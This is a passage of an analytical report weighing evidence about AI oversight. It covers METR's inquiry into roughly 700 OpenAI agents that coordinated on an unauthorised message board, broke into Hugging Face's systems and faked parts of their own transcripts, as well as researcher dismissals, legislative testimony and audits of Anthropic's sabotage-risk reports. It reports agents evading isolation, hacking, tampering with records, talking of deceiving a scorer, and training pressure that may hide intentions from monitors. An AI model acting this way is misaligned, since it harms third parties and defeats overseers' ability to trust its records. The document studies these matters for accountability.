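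Adler's record does not suggest loyalty to OpenAI. Fortune lists him among the former employees who sought to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. A year later he criticised Musk's own company. He is therefore harder to dismiss as a partisan of either side, though he may still lean towards stricter safety rules for everyone.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before he left in 2024, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes external audits and proposes standards for them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, its main statement of those standards, defines an audit strictly and sets out four assurance levels. AVERI has said that its donors include current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives. These donors may want more scrutiny of their employers, but AVERI still depends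 partly on money from people in the industry it wants others to audit.

Brundage's past matters less here than it would if he were accusing OpenAI of something. Readers can judge whether an auditor should take less on trust at each successive level without relying on his account of any meeting. They can also test the claim that no audit met the strict definition in January 2026, because a single published counterexample would refute it. But they can't check what the paper reports about companies' private pilots with outside researchers, because that depends on what its authors had heard.

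Brundage's experience as an insider could still improve the standards. The paper's list of information for auditors leaves out interviews with former staff. AVERI could add them, along with rules for recording how each interviewee knew what they reported, what they now own and who they now work for.

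## METR's inquiry at OpenAI and the dismissal of three researchers

Watchdog groups work mostly from public material, but in the summer of 2026 METR examined records inside OpenAI and questioned its staff. That July, during a hacking test, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) coordinated on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during the test.

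METR published its findings on 26 August. About five weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them had been METR's technical contact at the company, and he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR.

### What OpenAI let METR examine

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, joined them under a contract with METR. On 29 July the team agreed seven questions with OpenAI. The questions covered which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.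 The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope. OpenAI wrote a separate report on the incident, which the team did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. Readers of METR's report can therefore learn a lot about what the agents did, but very little about whether OpenAI had managed them responsibly.

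METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000.

The investigators were free to outline the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond these marked redactions. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

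### Three visits instead of one

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. The investigators told OpenAI in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the material was. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

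The investigators had meanwhile found a way to test whether the set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board, identified 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a new set of about 1,200 transcripts, assembled with a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the investigators sampled another 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and almost all the others to a particular agent.

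Any auditor with two overlapping sets of records can run this kind of test. It catches gaps left by accident or through a poor search, but would miss events that a company had removed from both sets, and OpenAI had supplied both sets here.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that some agents had tampered with their own transcripts, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such fakes, and all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have had less than a third of the relevant transcripts and would not have known about the tampering.

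### What came from records and what came from staff

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers working on the incident. They asked how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and how the researchers interpreted the agents' behaviour. Most of the findings come from the records, but the report also depends on statements from OpenAI and its staff.

| Claim | What it rests on | Could the investigators check it? |
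|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Board records and transcripts | Yes, by comparing the two |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, sorted by an AI model | Partly, by reading a selection |
| Nothing critical to the attack happened between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's statement | No, they had one transcript from before 6 July |
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's statement | Partly, they noticed no sign of redaction |
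| Agents had improvised message boards since at least May | Several researchers, and a conference talk by OpenAI | No, it was out of scope |
| OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases | One researcher | No, it was out of scope |

The last claim may be the most useful thing anyone told the investigators. If OpenAI had rewarded agents for cooperating, that could help explain why hundreds of them joined a project they recognised as out of bounds. The transcripts can't show how OpenAI trained the agents, so the investigators needed someone to tell them. But the agreed scope prevented the investigators from following up, and the report mentions the remark without assessing it.

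Former employees would probably have helped little with these seven questions, because the attack was only weeks old. They could have helped more with matters OpenAI had excluded, such as whether staff had warned about the agents' earlier message boards and how managers had responded.

### When an AI model reads the evidence

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not read them all. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked samples of the analysis but had to rely on much of the rest without checking it.

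The model made some plain errors, leaving out a large amount of data from one chart and once reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators were more concerned that its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission.

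Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise the records, although it was related to the models under investigation and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators saw no evidence that it had deliberately misled them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

The model's leniency can have little effect on the message counts, which come from simple text searches. The investigators also reported finding only weak examples of agents trying to deceive people, but that result depends heavily on what the model flagged, and they warned that clearer examples might exist. They also thought the model might have made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was, so its errors did not necessarily all make the incident look milder.

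One remedy would be to have another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts. OpenAI would have to let a competitor's product process some of its most sensitive records, and it might well refuse. A model that runs on computers at OpenAI's offices would reduce that risk.

### How independent the inquiry was

The investigators could reasonably call their work independent. OpenAI did not pay them, they designed their own analyses, and they persuaded the company to share four times as many transcripts as it had first selected. They published results that embarrassed OpenAI and explained at length what they could not establish. The report also alarmed people at other companies, including Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned days later.

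OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered, supplied all the data, provided the model used to read it, and could remove non-public information from the result. The investigators could not query the unreleased research model that about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI said that it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

METR also had reasons to treat OpenAI gently. It needs good relations with developers, who can refuse it access. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Few auditors admit this, and the admission helps readers see which way the report might lean, but they still can't know what the investigators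 would have written otherwise.

These pressures affect the report's tone and omissions more than its main facts. The investigators had the transcripts, so OpenAI would have struggled to talk them out of a count of 700 agents. It could more easily have persuaded them to soften a sentence or drop a criticism of the company. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the lack of discussion of OpenAI's management is not evidence that the management was sound, because the terms excluded that subject.

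### Greenblatt's role

Greenblatt's known views leaned the other way. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that he had publicly urged an investigation before METR contracted him to help with one. That summer he had also drafted a proposal for companies to avoid new designs that would let models reason at length while writing down less of their reasoning. METR has since hired him.

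Greenblatt had some interest in the attack proving serious, since a trivial incident would have made his call for an investigation look excessive. The inquiry also relied on the agents' written reasoning, so its success strengthened the case for his proposal to keep that reasoning readable. Still, he could have called for an investigation without having decided what it would find. Someone who believed that OpenAI had done nothing wrong might also have wanted outsiders to confirm it.

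These interests could have influenced which anecdotes the report included, how it described them and how strongly it recommended similar inquiries. They are much less likely to have distorted the numbers. Greenblatt had two co-authors, and OpenAI, which had the same records and a strong incentive to object to an inflated figure, commented on several drafts. The report also includes findings that someone who wanted to alarm readers might have left out. For example, the agents talked about deceiving an automated scoring system rather than people, and the investigators did not find that any agent had managed to rewrite the earlier parts of its transcript.

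His later job doesn't show that the findings were biased either. If he and METR were already discussing it in August, he had a reason to please METR, but METR wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI. METR could help clarify this by publishing the dates of those discussions. The job does matter to readers who assumed that the two organisations involved had checked each other. Greenblatt was already working under METR's contract, and the three investigators produced one joint analysis, so the report counts as a single source.

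His co-author Cotra gave her own opinion in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published the same week as the report. She called the attack a "major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The title suggests that the evidence changed her mind. If so, her alarm was at least partly a result of the inquiry. Other people might still have been less worried after reading the same transcripts.

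### The three dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. According to Hindustan Times, its security staff called in several researchers, including Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

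Korbak had been METR's technical contact. He says he argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on a proposal, similar to Greenblatt's, that companies keep models' reasoning visible. Wang had campaigned for slower development of the most advanced AI.

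The researchers posted a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October, and OpenAI answered on X the next morning, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. In its answer, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

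ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak's reply that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal messages | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice, and Korbak's job was to talk to METR | Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni used Signal and disappearing messages | The written policy at the time, surviving messages, and how OpenAI treated others who used Signal |
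| Suspected leak | The three mishandled sensitive information; its investigators suspected a leak through Greenblatt | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | The Information's article exists, but doesn't show who its sources were; Greenblatt denies leaking to it | Records of who knew the details in the article, and what the three sent to Greenblatt |
| The executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave repeated access as its reason; a spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Wang's detailed account and the spokeswoman's remark | Requests to the IT department, mail logs and her message to the executive |
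| Missing written explanation | It keeps employment matters private and sees no use in a public exchange | They heard reasons only in conversation and got no written account of what they had mishandled | OpenAI's general statements | The investigation's findings and any notes of the exit meetings |

The dispute about the email would be the easiest to resolve. Wang says she asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and again after she opened the email. If she did, the IT department should have both requests. Mail logs may show how often she opened the executive's messages, but they might not show whether she meant to, because her phone displayed the two inboxes together.

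The suspected leak is much harder to investigate. A journalist would refuse to name a source, and several people at OpenAI presumably knew about Astra's design. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about his proposal and removed company secrets before sharing it. If OpenAI can find the version he sent, it can check for secrets he missed. Finding none would not rule out other disclosures in messages that no longer exist.

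OpenAI may reasonably worry about messages it can't inspect, because its investigators can't confirm they were harmless. But the messages' disappearance is weak evidence of wrongdoing if, as Korbak says, many people in the industry use the same setting for security. The researchers also can no longer use the missing messages to clear themselves.

### Whether the reasons were a pretext

All three researchers had worried publicly about AI before OpenAI dismissed them. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter, thezvi, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad to be allowed to say so. His post fits OpenAI's statement that it tolerates criticism. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, so Wang's signature alone doesn't explain why OpenAI chose her. But all three had also pressed for more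 cooperation with outside researchers, and Korbak and Balesni had regular contact with such researchers.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni recalled OpenAI telling him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. Korbak recalled that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details. OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

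These accounts partly overlap. OpenAI may sincerely have dismissed Korbak for mishandling information, and the handling it objected to may have been his contact with an auditor. It could then be true both that the company didn't punish him for raising concerns and that he lost his job over his work with METR.

OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish the details, since they could damage the researchers' reputations or reveal secrets it wants to protect. This doesn't explain why it would not give the researchers its reasons privately in writing, as Balesni has invited it to do. Its lawyers may have advised against it because a written explanation could become evidence if the researchers sued. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the company had good grounds, used a pretext, or acted on a real but minor violation that it would have forgiven in someone else. California's lawsuit might make some of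 the records public, since it cites the Hugging Face attack.

### What the dismissals mean for other sources

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in showing that OpenAI did harm by dismissing him. But the effect he describes would be unsurprising even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Their former colleagues know that the company examined personal phones and that contact with METR came up in at least one exit meeting. They don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so they can't be sure how to avoid doing it.

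OpenAI tried to reassure staff by saying that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. It could make these assurances more convincing by telling staff which rules the three researchers had broken, without publishing the evidence.

After these dismissals, current staff may give evaluators shorter answers, and evaluators may wrongly conclude that there is less to report. Some employees will wait until they have left to talk, or will turn to journalists instead, which will make their accounts harder to check.

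The three researchers are now former employees, and they know things about METR's inquiry that METR's report doesn't cover. Korbak could describe how OpenAI settled the scope and what it refused to provide. He is in an open dispute with the company, which gives him a reason to describe its motives harshly. But he says he complained about METR's limited access while he worked there, and his messages from the time could confirm this.

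### Rules for contact with auditors

In their letter, the researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its public promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers. A research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company strongly agreed with all three recommendations.

The letter, as quoted by thezvi, also urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Korbak has called on AI companies in general to write such rules.

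To prevent a repeat of this dispute, the rules would have to specify which applications staff may use with auditors, whether messages may disappear, which subjects staff may not discuss, and what happens to someone who reveals a secret by mistake. An official channel that keeps every message would protect employees from false accusations of leaking. Korbak used OpenAI's internal Slack for some of his exchanges with Greenblatt. But the company can read such a channel, so staff would also need a confidential way to contact auditors about their own managers.

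OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors include one with Apollo Research, under which OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

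OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the approved list. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but is little use to an employee who wants to report a manager's decision without the manager finding out. Approved employees have some protection because they can show that the company agreed to the conversation.

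Apollo secured some protection for its findings. Mowshowitz quotes terms that forbid OpenAI from redacting material simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The relationship has continued, and METR is one of the four assessors, but its first assignment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

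The former employees consider these terms a retreat from Altman's promise on 12 September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Korbak called the November announcement a quiet withdrawal of that promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. The auditors could confirm what they asked for and what OpenAI offered, if their agreements allow it.

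## Testimony to legislators by William Saunders and Jacob Coxon

Legislators can have powers that METR lacked at OpenAI. A committee with subpoena power can put a former employee under oath, question the company about the testimony and demand records that would show who is right. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and testified to the New York City Council four weeks later. Both men described things they could have seen at work and also made predictions about AI, and no committee can check the predictions in the same way.

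### Saunders's claim about stolen models

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the safety team that became Superalignment. He resigned on 15 February 2024, according to an interview by the AI critic Gary Marcus (*Scoop*). Seven months later, he told the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security. He said there were "long periods" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards.

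Saunders could have known about the vulnerabilities at first hand, for example by finding that he could open files meant for someone else. But he did not say whether he found them himself, heard about them from a colleague or read about them in a security notice. He is less likely to have known directly what hundreds of other people could do, although he could have inferred it if they had the same permissions. He gave no dates and did not say that anyone had taken a model.

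OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or denied the claim. The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* includes a statement from the company that it took no shortcuts in its safety process, but that statement answered complaints about the week of tests on GPT-4o. OpenAI's silence on theft isn't an admission, since companies rarely discuss their security weaknesses in public. Access permissions, security reviews and fault reports from Saunders's time there could show whether he was right, but nobody seems to have published any, so the claim is still untested. Inspecting OpenAI's security today would not settle it, because the company may have fixed any problem since.

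Saunders also said that Superalignment's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He would have known about shortages on his own team. But the leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left three months after he did, so he had to rely on their accounts of why they resigned.

### His forecast

Saunders told the senators it was "plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in as little as three years, by September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. His main example was OpenAI's model o1, announced a few days before the hearing. He said that OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computing competition to winning a gold medal, and that o1 had done better than he did after he had trained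 for it for years at school.

His experience helped him judge how hard the competition was. But he had left OpenAI long before the announcement, and the result was public. Marcus, who agreed with him about how companies should govern AI, did not expect AGI within a few years.

In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that its latest model represented AGI, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. This gives some support to Saunders, who called AGI within three years plausible, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in making the claim, and an outsider would want evidence that the model outperforms people at most paid work. If no such system exists by September 2027, Saunders won't clearly have been wrong, because he didn't call that timeline likely.

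### Coxon's job and what he could have seen

Coxon reached legislators through social media before any of them had questioned him. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned, that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology might wipe out humanity this decade. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported nearly 76 million views within hours. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread, and Representative Ted Lieu cited it as another reason to pass a bill on an AI "kill switch".

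Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a programme for researchers new to AI, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* says he moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more transparent about safety.

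Coxon says he worked at Anthropic for four months, but this is disputed. International Business Times reported that he was at OpenAI until July, and Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quotes a commentator who cited a photograph from a July conference and claimed to have proof that he was at Anthropic for less than two months. Anthropic could settle this by confirming his start date. The length of his employment affects how much he could have learned about Anthropic, but he had also spent about three years at OpenAI.

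He was not on a safety team at either company, so he had no special insight into whether they completed their safety tests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that competition would force it to cut corners later. He also thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, says his complaint was that the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, not that it was fake.

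An investigator looking for a broken rule at Anthropic would therefore have learned little from Coxon. He rejects the word "whistleblower", saying he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private.

| Statement by Coxon | Where he made it | How he could know | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | X, September | Conversations with colleagues | An anonymous survey of staff |
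| Models know when someone is testing them | Interview with Mills, September | His daily work | Records of the models' reasoning during tests |
| He raised his concerns with his managers at Anthropic before he left | Reported by Mint, October | He was there | His messages and the managers' recollections |
| Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path | New York City Council, October | A forecast | Nothing available now |
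| Anthropic plans to let models build their successors as early as 2027 | Interview with the news agency AFP, November | Perhaps from plans he saw or heard about | Anthropic's research plans |

### Anthropic's response

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment, but two of its researchers did. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (make it act as intended). Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad within a few years, and that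 senior staff tend to worry more.

Hubinger knows his own beliefs and had no obvious reason to invent one that embarrassed his employer, so his post is good support for Coxon's claim that some of the people building AI fear it could kill everyone. It doesn't confirm Coxon's date, because Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036 and Coxon's claim only to 2030. It also doesn't show how many employees agree, since people who disagreed had less reason to reply.

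The agreement between Hubinger and Coxon also does not show that extinction is more likely, because they may have formed their views from the same evidence and discussions in the field. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic lacked a plan is probably more useful to an auditor, because Anthropic can answer it by producing one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

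### Critics of his background and motives

Townhall, a conservative news site, reported that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. It added that three well-known campaigners, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. Townhall conceded that none of this necessarily disproved what he said.

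In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) described Coxon as a believer in AI doom who had joined the companies and then chosen when to speak, with help from an organised network. Goertzel also thought Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. The profile in Hindustan Times partly supports this criticism. It says Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, while at school. But it also quotes a former OpenAI colleague who considered him a "normal researcher", and describes a friend who tried and failed to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous. He would probably not have needed persuading if he had joined OpenAI to expose it.

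If Coxon expected a catastrophe before he joined OpenAI, his forecast gives outsiders less information about what he found there. He says that this year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack that METR investigated, changed his mind about staying. Messages from before and after the attack could show how much his views changed.

Accounts differ on who helped Coxon go public. When a television interviewer asked whether he had worked with any third parties on going public, he answered, "Not at all." He has since said that he made the decision alone and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety. Mint reports that he met Kokotajlo before quitting. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum copy of a Pirate Wires post, cites unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews.

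Whether his denial was false depends on what he understood by "working with third parties" and on when DEY. started work, if it did any. The firm's emails could show this. If he misled the interviewer, his other unsupported statements would deserve less trust. But professional publicity mostly explains how so many people heard him, and Hubinger's agreement doesn't depend on who booked the interviews.

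### The equity he gave up

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic staff must stay six months before their equity vests and that he left two months short of that. If the critics' dates are right, he had more than two months left. Nobody has published the size of his grant, but Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public that November, so even a small grant could have been valuable.

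Coxon lost the equity by resigning, and would have lost it even if he had said nothing. In 2024, by contrast, Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned to stay free to criticise OpenAI. Still, Coxon could have stayed two more months, collected his first shares and then made the same announcement. He didn't, which is fairly good evidence that he wanted to leave urgently and makes a purely financial motive less plausible.

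Coxon gave up equity when he left, which is evidence that he is sincere. This supports his claim that colleagues told him they feared extinction, since he can hardly be mistaken about that and the main doubt is whether he is honest. It is almost no evidence about whether AI will escape human control. The main danger with a forecast is honest error, and people who sincerely expect a disaster will give up money whether or not it is coming.

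He also kept his OpenAI equity, which gave him a reason to want Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to do badly. But he criticised both companies and called for a slowdown that could reduce the value of both. At Stanford University on 9 November he called the stake "blood money" and said he liked money. A few days later he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He did not name the organisations, so nobody can yet check whether he has kept the promise.

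### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October the Council heard Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as well as representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the schedule listed 14 panels with dozens of speakers. Coxon said that the companies were being "extremely reckless" and that people did not yet know how to control any AI system.

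An oath makes deliberate lying riskier, although lying to Congress can be a crime even without one. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) says that the company representatives testified under oath, but doesn't say whether Coxon did. An oath would have made little difference to his forecast, because a witness who says "I think" is lying only if he doesn't believe what he says. It would matter more for a factual claim, such as Saunders's about access controls.

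The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none was acceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best". The exchange revealed something about OpenAI's attitude, but the Council could not have verified a number even if Dwyer had given one.

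Council members also asked about the researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, a matter that could be checked against records. Dwyer said that she had not been involved and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. A company that chooses its own witness can send someone who honestly doesn't know the answer. The Council could avoid this problem by asking in advance for the person who decided on the dismissals, or by requiring a written reply with the relevant documents.

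### How committees choose witnesses and follow up

Coxon testified at the request of Menin, who was sponsoring some of the bills under discussion, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He qualified his support for her programme, saying that a kill switch might help in the short term but would not be enough without a slowdown. The Decoder names three witnesses besides Saunders at the Senate hearing: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees of Meta and Google. All four wanted stronger regulation, which the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, was about to propose.

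Legislators who want a law have good reason to call people who can explain why it is needed, but a panel like this can't show how common its members' views are among former staff. Senators could have tested Saunders's claim about theft better by also calling someone who ran OpenAI's security at the time.

New York heard from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they agreed to come only after Menin's office warned of subpoenas. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received a subpoena and still sent nobody. A subpoena is of little use on the day of a hearing if a company can ignore it until a court acts, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce this one.

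Questioning at a hearing is also usually brief. Legislators often have a few minutes each and may spend them on speeches, whereas a lawyer in Musk's lawsuit could take Sutskever through his memo claim by claim. A record of the testimony partly makes up for this by letting others find the gaps later. Saunders submitted his statement in writing, and NYC Public Advocate (2026) links to a video of the New York hearing. Comparing Coxon's remarks shows that he said in September that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but in October he called the companies extremely reckless. He may think that building such systems at all is reckless, but a council member could ask him in writing which decisions he meant.

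Menin also invited current and former employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). One of her bills would pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting fines. The reward could attract exaggerated claims as well as true ones, though nobody would be paid unless the city established a violation. It would not pay someone like Coxon, whose main complaint is about legal conduct. The Council could not quote confidential accounts as public testimony, but it could use them to decide which documents to demand.

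## METR's ties to Anthropic and the rules meant to limit an auditor's sympathies

METR sees much of its evidence in private, so readers of its reports have to trust its judgement. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Critics argue that METR is too close to the company to judge it fairly.

### What METR relied on in 2025

The first of the five was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in harmful ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

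Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its report, a draft review by an internal team and samples of its test data. METR sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, for example that METR knew of every unusual ability the model had. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

METR then tried to check those answers with employees who had not seen them. This was a good way to keep the sources independent, because employees can't simply repeat answers they haven't read. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. But by the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and the company's answers. One interview might expose an obvious falsehood, but it can't test answers about work the employee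 knew nothing about.

Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes monitoring less reliable. When METR followed up to ask for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would probably not have found the mistake if Anthropic had repeated its first answer.

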